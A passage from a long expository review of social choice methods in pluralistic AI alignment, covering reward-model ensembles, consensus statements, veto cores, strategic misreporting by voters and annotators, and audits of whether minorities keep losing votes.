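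The amount of training data may also explain part of the result. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, so keeping every rating provided about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer. Requiring full agreement left only a small fraction of the answers. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it produced only one rating per answer, as majority voting did. Its advantage over majority voting therefore probably comes from the dissenting ratings, which affect the average even when they are outvoted.

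## Offering several answers or finding a common statement

Developers can keep several answers available or look for a single statement that both camps accept, instead of giving each user one camp's answer.

### Several models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models that each choose one answer from every pair. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if the total weight of the models that choose an answer equals the share of people who prefer it. Developers then train a separate language model on each reward model, so no single model has to represent everyone, which reduces the risk of preference collapse.

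Two united camps need only two reward models, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The developers can show users a slate containing both models' answers, match each user with one model, or draw a model at random in proportion to its weight. When the camps want different answers, the results are:

| What users get | Minority user sees own camp's answer | Majority user sees minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
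| One model that follows the majority | 0% | 0% |
| A slate with both answers | 100% | 100% |
| A model matched to the user | 100% | 0% |
| A model drawn at random by weight | 30% | 30% |

The slate and the matched model would serve a minority of 5% just as well, if one of the models represents it. The random draw gives each camp a share proportional to its size, as drawing one voter at random does. A slate takes longer to read, and it doesn't help when a system has to choose one action, because a self-driving car can't both swerve and stay on course.

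When people get a model matched to their camp, they don't see the other camp's answer. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes experiments in which chatbots that validated people's beliefs made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants thought these chatbots were unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them were biased, although both kinds were equally biased in opposite directions. A model matched to a camp wouldn't necessarily flatter people, but it would also mostly tell them what they already think. This is one reason Halpern and colleagues prefer a handful of models to one for every user.

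A handful of reward models can be enough to represent divided opinion. A single model can favor only one answer, so on a question that splits people 70/30, its best option is the majority's answer, which leaves a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. If developers could build k models, each copying the preferences of a randomly chosen person, the expected squared error would be 0.7 × 0.3/k, or about 0.02 with ten models, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of models needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error allowed.

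Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one step by step. They fit one reward model to the observed shares of annotators who preferred each answer, train the next on the remaining error, and readjust the weights after each addition. They tested this on four datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of answers, though in one dataset the raters were models. Sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single model that always sides with the majority could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

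That comparison is fairly easy to win, since a single model that reported a probability could predict 70%. The tests also measured how reward models rank answers, not whether minority users got answers they preferred.

A calibrated set of reward models may still fail a minority that loses on every question. Suppose the same 30% of people dissent on two questions, and the set has ten equally weighted models. If three models give the minority's answer to the first question and a different three give its answer to the second, the set is perfectly calibrated on both questions, but no model gives both of the minority's answers. Pairwise shares don't show whether the same people dissent on both questions, and Halpern and colleagues don't try to recover the underlying groups.

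Their method for removing extreme models can also remove a minority's only model. It measures how often each model disagrees with a randomly chosen person, then compares that rate to the lowest any model could achieve. Suppose 10% of people oppose the other 90% on everything. The majority's model disagrees with a random person 10% of the time and the minority's model 90% of the time. If developers discard every model that disagrees more than three times as often as the best one, they discard the minority's model. The average error rises only from 0 to 0.01, so the set still looks well calibrated.

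Halpern and colleagues also doubt that calibration is always appropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

### Slates of written opinions

A slate can also summarize what a population thinks. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (*Generative Social Choice*, 2023) collected free-text opinions from 100 people and condensed them into five statements. A language model writes candidate statements and predicts how much each participant would agree with them. A voting rule then fills the slate so that each statement represents 20 people. It looks for a statement that 20 people strongly support, adds it, sets those 20 aside and repeats the search among the rest.

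If the 100 people form camps of 70 and 30 with nothing in common, a slate of five statements guarantees the majority three and the minority one. The fifth has to cover the ten people left over from each camp. A united minority of 10 would need a slate of at least ten to be guaranteed a statement.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called this the only method so far with a proven guarantee of representation. The guarantee originally assumed that the language model's predictions were accurate. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved a weaker version that holds when the predictions are only approximately accurate. Their version also assigns each statement a cost and requires the slate to stay within a budget.

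### Compressing many rankings into a few

Choosing a small set of models resembles a more general problem, which Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, call ranking compression. The task is to replace n people's rankings with k rankings that represent them fairly. Each of the k rankings stands for n/k people, and the researchers define fairness in three ways:

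- Positional proportionality: if at least t × n/k people place an option among their top five, for example, at least t of the new rankings must do so too.
- Pairwise proportionality: if at least t × n/k people prefer one option to another, at least t of the new rankings must agree with them.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions: if at least t × n/k people rank the same set of options above all others, in any order, at least t of the new rankings must have that set at the top.

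Suppose 70 people submit one ranking and 30 submit its reverse. If these 100 rankings are compressed into ten, the majority gets seven and the minority three. If they are compressed into four, each stands for 25 people, so the minority is sure of one. With only three, a group needs at least 33⅓ people to be sure of one, so all three could be copies of the majority's ranking.

Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that the positional and solid-coalition requirements can always be met and that a computer can find a suitable set of rankings quickly. But pairwise proportionality is sometimes impossible. For any k of at least 2 and any n of at least k + 2, they construct a population for which no set of k rankings satisfies it.

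Their smallest example tries to replace four people's rankings of 24 options with two rankings. If all four people prefer x to y, both new rankings must do so, and if exactly two people do, at least one must. The options form four linked cycles that alternate between unanimous and two-person preferences. Any ranking that respects all the unanimous preferences violates every two-person preference in at least one cycle. The other ranking would then have to satisfy every preference in that cycle, which is impossible because it would place an option above itself.

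Such populations may be rare. A computer search found no failure when compressing four rankings into two with up to seven options. Pairwise proportionality is also always possible for two kinds of structured opinion:

- Preferences are single-peaked if the options can stand on a line, like tax rates, so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. A set of rankings then exists that meets all three requirements and is itself single-peaked.
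- Preferences are single-crossing if the people can stand in a line so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one is on one side and everyone who prefers the other is on the other side. The new rankings can then come from real members of the population, and they satisfy the pairwise and solid-coalition requirements.

Two united camps are always single-crossing, because they can be placed at opposite ends of the line. The impossibility therefore matters for populations that divide in many different ways, not for those split into two such camps.

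Requiring the new rankings to be those of real people can make the three requirements impossible to meet, even when preferences are single-peaked. Halpern, Liu and colleagues give an example with four people and six options in which no pair of people's rankings meets any of the three. Relaxing pairwise proportionality can also make it too weak. If groups must be twice as large to be entitled to each ranking, any ranking and its reverse, in equal numbers, will satisfy the weaker requirement, even if nobody holds either view.

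### Separate agreements for separate groups

The value agreements of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also keep several outputs, but people form groups through negotiation. Each person starts with their own numerical values and a tolerance for differences. At every step, people move towards the values of those within their tolerance, but also back towards their own original values. Links break when two people's values differ too much, and each group that remains connected settles on a shared set of values.

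The outcome for a minority depends on how large a difference in position people tolerate. Suppose 70 people are at 0 and 30 are at 1 on some scale. If the distance between the two groups exceeds their tolerance, each keeps its own position. If they tolerate the distance and everyone cares equally about the issue, both groups move to the mean, 0.3.

The researchers applied the method to the values of 876 people who took part in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The widest tolerance produced a single agreement for everyone, and narrower settings produced 3, 8 and 45 groups. The researchers preferred eight, which gave nearly the same range of satisfaction as 45. One of these eight groups ranked becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider first among six policies, and another ranked it last. In a second test, on 36 countries' attitudes to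 religion, divorce and same-sex parents, an intermediate tolerance produced two groups, one mainly Eastern European but including Italy and Portugal, and the other mainly Western European.

The researchers measured satisfaction by how close each agreement was to a person's original values, so the higher satisfaction they found with several agreements was almost inevitable. By this measure, satisfaction would be perfect if each of the 876 people formed a group of one. The researchers also set everyone's tolerance from the distances between participants, rather than asking participants how far they would compromise. At the narrowest tolerance, most people joined one large group and many of the others were left alone.

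### A statement that no large group can block

When there can be only one outcome, the proportional veto core limits how bad it can be for each group. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the idea in 1981. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) summarizes it as the principle that x% of people should be able to veto x% of the options.

A group with share α blocks a statement if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − α of the statements to it. The core consists of the statements that no group blocks. With 100 statements, a united minority of 30% must prefer at least 71 others to a statement to block it, so it blocks its bottom 29. A united majority of 70% needs to prefer only 31 others, so it blocks its bottom 69.

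If the camps rank the statements in opposite orders, the minority blocks the majority's 29 favourites and the majority blocks everything from its 32nd choice down, which leaves the majority's 30th and 31st choices. If the statements are evenly spaced from the majority's position at 0 to the minority's at 1, the outcome is close to 0.3, which is also the mean.

A veto in a legislature protects the status quo, but here some statement has to win, so blocking bad ones pushes the outcome towards the middle. The protection is still modest, because a statement that the majority likes best and the minority ranks 71st out of 100 is in the core.

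The list of statements also matters. Suppose 70 people in the majority and 30 in the minority each write one statement, and everyone prefers all of their own camp's statements to the other camp's. The majority can then block all 30 minority statements and 39 of its own, while the minority can block the 29 it likes least. The winner must therefore be a majority statement, but not one of those 29. If someone filled the list with 80 statements hostile to the minority, its 29 vetoes could not remove them all.

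Online discussion platforms such as Polis use a different test called bridging, which favours statements with high approval in every cluster of users. This protects a small cluster as much as a large one if the software detects it as a cluster. The veto core protects every possible group without anyone having to identify it first.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for writing common statements is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues (2024) presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system repeats this until it has four winning drafts. The members then rank these four themselves, and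 the same voting rule chooses one. The members criticize it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new version.

In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. They chose the AI's statement in 56% of cases, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Participants judged the AI better at presenting the majority's position, but there was no significant difference in how well the AI and the human mediators included the minority's position.

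Disagreement within the groups also fell after AI mediation, but not in discussions without a mediator. This doesn't show that the minority did well, since disagreement would also fall if the minority gave in.

Tessler and colleagues looked for minority influence more directly. They divided each group into a majority and a minority by whether members had agreed with an initial statement. They converted the texts into numerical representations of their meaning and estimated how much each member's opinion contributed to the winning statement. Minority members' opinions had noticeable weight.

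Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this is only an average across many groups and that the voting rule doesn't guarantee it. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule, which always elects the statement that beats every other in one-on-one majority votes, if there is one. When 70% of a group share a favourite, that favourite wins however much the other 30% dislike it.

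They illustrate this with a language model that drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects the insult. Tessler and colleagues chose this rule because adding copies of a statement doesn't change the result, but here that property hurts the minority. Under the veto core, the minority can block the insult because it prefers the other 99 statements.

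Replacing the voting rule would help little if the group still chose from four statements. In a group of five, a lone dissenter has 20% of the votes, so to block a statement they would have to prefer more than 80% of the statements to it. This is impossible with four statements, because the other three make up only 75%, but with 16 the dissenter could block the three they like least.

Another objection, from Enríquez and colleagues, is that a system that writes the consensus itself may replace deliberation. They want AI to help people discover agreement among positions they have already expressed. The criticism round only partly addresses this concern, because participants respond to the machine's draft instead of writing their own.

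### Finding an acceptable statement by sampling

A language model can write more statements than a large population can rank, so Chooi and colleagues propose a simple procedure. It starts with a sample of statements. A person picked at random names the remaining statement they like least, and that statement is deleted. This repeats with a new random person each time until one statement is left. With 100 statements and a population split 70/30, the majority makes about 69 of the 99 deletions and the minority about 30, close to the number of statements each camp can block.

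A sample may misrepresent the population, so the guarantee allows some slack, ε. To block a statement, a group that makes up a fraction α of the population must prefer more than a fraction 1 − α + ε of all possible statements to it. With a slack of 0.1, a 30% minority could block about the worst 20% of statements instead of the worst 30%.

The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the slack. For a slack of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in Chooi and colleagues' proof calls for about 10,800 statements. They also prove that no procedure can do substantially better in the worst case. Nobody could pick the worst of thousands of texts, although people could compare two at a time.

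Much smaller samples were enough in their simulations. For each of six political topics, GPT-5-mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote one statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. The voting rules saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated how much slack the winning statement needed to be in the core of the full population. Less slack means better protection from being outvoted. The table gives the average slack in percentage points for three topics:

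| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Borda count | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Schulze rule | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Most first choices wins | 8.7 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Random statement | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| New statement written by a language model from the 20 statements | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The veto rule, a close relative of the sampling procedure, did best on every topic. But the Schulze rule needed only about one percentage point of slack even on abortion, so its lack of a guarantee did little harm in these populations. Choosing the statement that the most people ranked first did worse than picking one at random.

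Asking a language model to write the common statement worked well except when the voters differed from the general public. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, the model's statement on abortion needed 23 points of slack, compared with 18 for a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the 20 sampled voters reduced this to 11 points, while the veto rule needed 0.1.

These results are weak evidence about sharply divided populations. Chooi and colleagues described the topics in the table as polarizing because the voters' average agreement with statements was furthest from the middle of a 0-to-10 scale. If half the voters gave every statement 0 and the other half gave 10, the average would be 5, and the topic would count as the least polarizing possible. One language model also simulated all the voters, so they may have agreed with one another more than real people would.

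### Minority opinions in AI summaries

Slates and common statements both depend on language models to condense what people wrote. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu and colleagues tested whether 18 models do this as well for people with minority opinions as for others. They collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. Each model summarized all 1,000 opinions on a question.

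The researchers trained a smaller model on 3,600 human evaluations to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each person's opinion. They defined minorities in two ways. One group was people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The other was the roughly 10% of opinions whose content was most unusual, according to a numerical comparison of the texts.

| Group compared with everyone else | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
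|---|---|---|
| People who said they were in a minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People with unusual opinions | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Randomly chosen people | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

Every model represented self-described minorities less well, and most also represented groups with unusual opinions less well. The random groups were the same size as the groups with unusual opinions, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores in the main benchmark, which also covered qualities such as neutrality, differed by about 0.07.

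The scoring model could produce a similar gap, however, if it tends to give low scores to rare or hesitant opinions whatever the summary contains. The random groups would not reveal this. The model's scores correlated only moderately with human judgments (about 0.48), though much better than those of the general-purpose language models tested as judges.

People who called themselves a minority and people with unusual opinions barely overlapped, and neither group is the smaller camp when opinion splits in two. Those who called themselves a minority often expressed uncertainty, and many held views similar to those of other participants. On tariffs, the researchers looked for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and undecided people, so they found people with rare reasons for their position, such as a supporter who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race. A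 camp of 30% that repeats the same few arguments would be much easier for a model to detect, and the researchers didn't test how well summaries represent one.

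## What happens when groups misreport their preferences

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because voting against the option you prefer can only help the other one. Many methods that give a minority more than majority voting does are not strategyproof, so their results may change once people learn how they work.

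### How exaggeration defeats averaging

Suppose a majority of 70% has the preference vector (1, 0) and a minority of 30% has (0, 1). If both report truthfully, the minority wins 26% of contested cases.

The majority can take these cases back by exaggerating. It reports (0.904, −0.429), a vector about 25° from its true one, on the side away from the minority. The average is then

0.7 × (0.904, −0.429) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

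This points in the same direction as (1, 0), so the majority wins every contested case. If the features are the numbers of passengers and pedestrians spared, a majority that cares only about passengers gets this result by pretending to prefer that pedestrians die. People who answer pairwise comparisons can misreport in the same way, by answering as if they preferred that pedestrians die.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always restore its own direction, whatever the minority reports. Not everyone in the majority has to lie. With seven voters in the majority and three in the minority, three of the seven could report (0, −1), which cancels the three minority votes and leaves the other four to decide the direction. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that voters don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and where the average points.

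The minority has too little weight to pull the average onto its own vector by misreporting. It would have to cancel a truthful majority's push of 0.7 with its own 0.3. Its report can move the average at right angles to the majority's vector by at most 0.3, and the majority can cancel that with part of its 0.7. In this example, the minority's truthful report already pushes by the full 0.3. If the minority instead reported a vector 20° farther from the majority's true one, and the majority kept its misreport, the average would land about 2° past the majority's true vector, on the side away from the minority.

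Exaggerating its preferences helps a minority if the majority reports truthfully. When the two groups' true preference vectors are 60° apart, a 30% minority can raise its share of contested cases from 28% to 42% by reporting a vector 115° from the majority's.

For the case where both camps misreport, Feffer and colleagues look for a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports such that neither camp can gain by changing only its own. They prove that the majority wins every contested case in any such equilibrium. The minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, and the majority turns its own report just far enough the other way to cancel it. For a 30% minority, the two reports are then 115° apart, however close the true vectors are, so strategic reporting can make a mildly divided population look sharply split. Camps whose true vectors are 30° apart agree on 83% of pairs,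 but their reports agree on only 36%.

An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the true vectors is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). The limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and 138° for a 40% minority. Beyond that limit, each camp keeps changing its report in response to the other's. Suppose a 30% minority is 170° from the majority, and the majority has just brought the average back to its own vector. The minority can now reverse its sideways push, which sends the average 51° past the majority's vector on the other side. The average is then 139° from the minority's vector, measured the other way round the circle, instead of 170°. The majority responds by turning its report back the other way, and the cycle repeats.

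A directly opposed minority gets nothing by telling the truth, so it has the most reason to lie. Against a truthful majority, it could win 14% of contested cases by pretending to care about an unrelated feature. The proofs apply only when each camp settles on a single report. If both camps chose their reports unpredictably, the minority might win some cases.

### Hiding support for popular options

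Proportional voting rules favour voters who have won less, so a voter can gain by appearing to have lost. Suppose five voters elect three candidates by Proportional Approval Voting (PAV). Three voters approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. Candidates a and b are sure to win, and the question is who gets the third seat. One of d's two supporters can change the result by approving only d:

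| Committee | Points if everyone is truthful | Points if one voter hides support for a and b |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 8.50 | 7.00 |
| a, b, d | 8.17 | 7.33 |

The voter now gets all three candidates they like instead of two.

*Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) shows that this isn't unique to PAV. By a theorem first published in 2018, no rule for filling three or more seats from approval ballots can be both proportional and strategyproof. The theorem holds when there are more candidates than seats, the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats, and the rule doesn't elect candidates nobody approves.

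The theorem is strong because its conditions are weak. Its proportionality condition applies only when any two ballots are either identical or have no candidates in common. In that case, with k seats, a candidate must win if at least 1/k of the voters approve that candidate alone. Strategyproofness means only that voters can't leave names off their ballots to gain another winner they approve of while keeping the ones they had. Peters used a computer to find the contradiction for three voters, three seats and four candidates, then extended it by hand to larger elections.

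In a series of decisions, unlike in a committee election, the same option can win more than once. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar impossibility for elections in which parties can win several seats. Chandak and colleagues point out that such an election is the same as a series of decisions with identical options and ballots in every round. A rule for series of decisions has to handle that case, so it can't be both proportional and strategyproof in general.

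The theorem for parties applies only when the number of voters is a multiple of twice the number of seats, so it doesn't cover ten voters with ten questions. In that case, each voter could decide one question, which gives nobody a reason to lie and divides the questions seven to three. But this round-robin rule produced low satisfaction in simulations, and it can't give everyone a turn when thousands of people face ten questions.

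Rules that ignore past results avoid the problem. *Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024) shows that maximizing total satisfaction over a series of votes is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting. It also shows that every rule that maximizes the worst-off voter's satisfaction without using chance fails even a very weak version of this requirement.

A minority that does badly under a proportional rule can sometimes gain by hiding its support for popular options. In the earlier example with twenty questions, the majority of seven and the minority of three agreed on every second question, and sequential Phragmén gave the majority all ten contested ones. If the three leave their ballots blank on the questions where everyone agrees, the popular options still win, but the rule counts those wins only against the majority. The minority then wins five or six of the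 contested questions, depending on how ties are broken. If the majority also left those ballots blank, nobody would vote for the options that everyone wants. This kind of manipulation is impossible when the groups disagree on every question, because they have no shared options.

Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call the tactic free-riding. They prove that it can succeed under every rule in two broad families, one of which includes PAV, except the rule that maximizes total satisfaction. However, it can also backfire when a rule decides one issue at a time. In one of their examples, a voter pretends to oppose a unanimous choice and wins the next issue as a result. That win lowers the voter's priority, so the voter loses the last two issues and ends with two wins instead of three. Predicting whether free-riding will help requires knowing everyone's ballots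 on all issues and is computationally hard. In their simulations it helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was significant. The impossibility theorems show that some voter can gain in some situation, but they don't show that most voters would try.

### Drawing lots, medians and caps

Random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and follows that person's preferences, is both proportional and strategyproof. A voter's report matters only if that voter is drawn, and in that case a truthful report gives them the best result. The impossibility theorems don't rule out this method because they apply only to rules that don't use chance.

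Chance is also its main weakness. If an AI developer drew one person and used that person's preferences permanently, a 30% minority would have a 70% chance of losing every contested case. With a new draw for each of 1,000 contested cases, the minority would almost certainly win between 250 and 350. Feffer and colleagues cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser's doubt that one person's preferences should settle momentous decisions. The method also can't choose a compromise that is nobody's first choice. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank the answers A ≻ C ≻ B and 40% rank them B ≻ C ≻ A, it never chooses C, even if everyone likes C almost as much as their favourite.

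Choosing the median removes the incentive to exaggerate without using chance. On a scale such as a tax rate, someone already above the median can't raise it by reporting an even higher number. The drawback is that a united majority gets exactly what it wants. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median stays strategyproof if the organizers add fixed votes that belong to nobody. These votes can make the outcome proportional. For ten voters on a scale from 0 to 1, the organizers add nine votes at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If seven voters are at 0 and three at 1, the median of all nineteen votes is 0.3, the same as the mean of the ten real votes.

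Preference vectors are harder to aggregate because they have several dimensions. Feffer and colleagues report that taking the median of each weight separately is strategyproof for individuals, but that a group can manipulate it by acting together. The geometric median is not strategyproof in general. Under either median, a majority with identical preferences still determines the entire result.

Kim and colleagues allow some manipulation but require population-bounded manipulability, which means that a group can't push the probability of its favourite answer above a limit that depends on the group's size. Random dictatorship has the strictest limit, which is the group's share, α. Their own population-proportional algorithm has a limit of (1 + α)/2, so a group with 30% of the population could never push that probability above 65%. That is more than twice its share, but neither RLHF without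 a penalty nor Nash learning guarantees any such limit.

In the example with a compromise answer C, the new algorithm gives the 40% group's favourite, B, a probability of 29%. If that group falsely ranks C last, C's probability drops to zero and B's rises to 40%, the group's share. Because the group loses its chance of getting C, it benefits from lying only if its members consider C less than 40% as good as B (counting A as worthless). In the film-ranking test, a group's manipulation raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under one setting of the new algorithm.

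### Putting a lottery inside one model

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a single model can stand in for random dictatorship. They describe a model by its "impact" on the decisions it will face, each a choice between two options. For each decision, they subtract the second option's features from the first's and multiply the result by p − ½, where p is the model's probability of choosing the first option. The impact is the average of these products over all decisions. Multiplying the impact by a person's preference vector gives that person's welfare compared with tossing a coin every time.

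Suppose voters face only one kind of choice and split 70% to 30% on it. A model that always sides with the majority has an impact of +½ times the difference in features, and a model that always sides with the minority has an impact of −½ times that difference. Choosing between these models by drawing a voter at random gives an average impact of 0.7 × ½ − 0.3 × ½ = 0.2 times the difference. A single model that sides with the majority 70% of the time has the same impact, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

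When there are many kinds of choices, one set of model parameters can still match everybody's expected welfare under the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developers like. They don't have to store a separate model for each person. Only total welfare has to match, so the model may split individual decisions differently from the lottery.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules. Under these rules, each decision depends only on which option each person prefers, and extra support never hurts an option. Exaggerating doesn't help because strength of feeling doesn't count. The family also includes taking a majority vote on every decision, so strategyproofness alone doesn't protect a minority.

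Wojtowicz and colleagues show that RLHF can be equivalent to random dictatorship. This requires annotators who answer consistently, the same mix of annotators for every question, and the same mix of questions in training and use. The model must also answer with the probabilities fitted to the annotators' choices, which corresponds to an optimization strength of β = 1 and a starting model that gives every answer equal probability. Stronger optimization breaks the equivalence and can turn a 60/40 split into 98/2.

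Ignoring how strongly people feel can lose much of the possible benefit. In the earlier college-advice chatbot example, a random draw would mention the grant for low-income students only 20% of the time, achieving a fifth of the possible gain. That fraction would be smaller still if the group that needed the grant were smaller and had more at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit in the worst case.

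Such lopsided stakes didn't arise in the researchers' data on kidneys, food donations, self-driving cars and language-model answers, and random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible total welfare. But among the 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers, some still did worse than they would have if the model had chosen by coin toss. Maximizing total welfare subject to a minimum for each person can prevent this, but it rewards exaggeration again because the total depends on how strongly people say they feel.

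### Changing whose values count

A strategyproof rule removes the reward for lying about one's preferences, but people can also change which preferences exist to be combined. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, gives an extreme example in which someone kills everyone who holds a rival ethical view. An AI system built to follow the values of everyone alive then finds unanimous support for the killer's view.

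Baum distinguishes between manipulating whose values a system counts, how it measures those values and how it combines them. The system's designers can include only their allies, ask loaded questions or draw districts that favour one side. Other people can intimidate voters, forcibly assimilate a group or hack the system. If AI systems ever counted as members of society, their owners could create supporters by copying the software.

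Proportional rules change the incentives for this kind of manipulation. Under majority rule, a camp with 70% of the population gains nothing by shrinking the other camp, but under a proportional rule it always gains something. In a group of ten, if two of the three minority voters were left out of the count, the majority's share of decisions would rise from 70% to 87.5%. When the camps are nearly equal, however, excluding a few people can hand every decision to the other side under majority rule, but it barely changes a proportional result.

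Baum's definition of manipulation also covers ethics teaching and open debate, because they change people's values, though he considers both mostly good. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. They can't derive it from society's combined values, because the standard helps determine what those values are. One of his suggestions is to follow society's values only within limits set by another ethical theory, much like Kazeev and Phan's floor. He concedes that designers could manipulate those limits too.

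When Baum wrote, few AI systems combined a whole society's values, and most of those that did were research projects. His more violent scenarios therefore concern much more powerful future systems. But developers already decide whose values count when they choose annotators. If RLHF works like a random draw, a group that makes up 30% of the population but 5% of the annotators gets 5% of the influence, even if everyone answers honestly.

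## Checking real votes for groups that keep losing

Proofs and simulations depend on assumptions about how people vote, so finding out whether a real group keeps losing requires an audit of past votes. The auditor identifies the groups, counts their wins, weights the questions by importance, and compares the result with what would be expected from chance and group size.

### How to audit a series of votes

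An auditor can start with known groups, such as ethnic groups or neighbourhoods, or look for groups in the votes. Because ballots are secret, linking votes to known groups requires another source, such as an exit poll that asks people leaving the polling station how they voted. Some US counties publish anonymous records of complete ballots, which an auditor can use to group people who voted similarly.

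Groups found this way may have lost only by chance. If 1,000 people answered ten questions by tossing coins, about one of them would lose all ten, so an auditor who picked out the voters who lost most often would always find what looks like a persistent minority. It is safer to form the groups from half of the questions and count their wins on the other half.

The next step is to count wins on all questions and on contested ones. Suppose a united minority of 30% has voted on 50 questions, and four of them were aimed at the minority, such as a proposal to restrict the use of its language:

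| Questions | Number | Minority's wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps want the same outcome | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| Contested, not aimed at the minority | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Contested, aimed at the minority | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| All contested questions | 24 | 3 | 12.5% |
| All questions | 50 | 29 | 58% |

The minority won three contested questions because enough majority voters sided with it. It got the result it wanted 58% of the time overall, but it lost every question aimed at it.

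Weighting the questions by importance lowers the overall success rate. If minority voters care five times as much about each of the four targeted questions as about any other, their weighted success rate is 29/(46 + 4 × 5), or 44%. Votes don't show how much people care, so the weights must come from surveys or someone's judgment, and the auditor should set the weights before counting.

Finally, the auditor needs a baseline for the results. The winning side of a yes-or-no vote always contains more than half of the voters, so the average voter wins more than half the time, and a success rate above 50% is unremarkable. In this example, the majority camp got its way on 47 of the 50 questions, or 94%.

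For contested questions, the natural benchmark for a group's wins is its share of the population. The minority won three of the 24 questions, while a proportional share would be about seven. If a voter were drawn at random to decide each question, the minority would have a 30% chance of winning each one and would win three or fewer about 4% of the time. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

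The four targeted questions are too few for such a test. A group with a 30% chance of winning each one would lose all four 24% of the time. Those losses may still matter more to the minority than all its other losses, so the auditor should report them separately.

### Ethnic minorities in California

In *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002) counted how often voters were on the winning side of California ballot propositions, which are proposed laws that residents vote on directly. They used 17 exit polls from 1978 to 2000, covering 51 propositions and 195,019 reported votes. Around 2000, white people made up 68% of the state's voters, Latinos 19%, Asian Americans 7% and black people 6%.

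The table shows the estimated chance that a voter was on the winning side. For the second column, the researchers selected 15 propositions on the issues that minorities named as most important in surveys, such as education, crime and jobs. A group counts as cohesive if more than 60% of its members voted the same way.

| Voter | All propositions | Most important issues | Voter's own group was cohesive | Aimed at minorities |
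|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 59% | – | 71% |
| Black | 60% | 59% | 61% | 64% |
| Asian American | 60% | 59% | 63% | 56% |
| Latino | 59% | 52% | 60% | 40% |

Hajnal and colleagues conclude that California's system had little overall bias against minorities, but that Latinos regularly lost on the few propositions aimed at minorities. Eight of 128 initiatives and referendums since 1970 were of this kind, including measures to deny public services to illegal immigrants, end affirmative action and dismantle bilingual education. The researchers had complete data on six of the eight.

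However, the percentages in the table describe hypothetical voters who differ in ethnicity but have the same income, education, age, party and ideology. This comparison is good for testing whether ethnicity makes a difference by itself, but less suited to testing whether a group keeps losing, because a Latino voter who loses for being poor or liberal has still lost. Without the adjustment, white voters won 61% of the time and the three minorities 56%, a gap of five percentage points instead of two or three.

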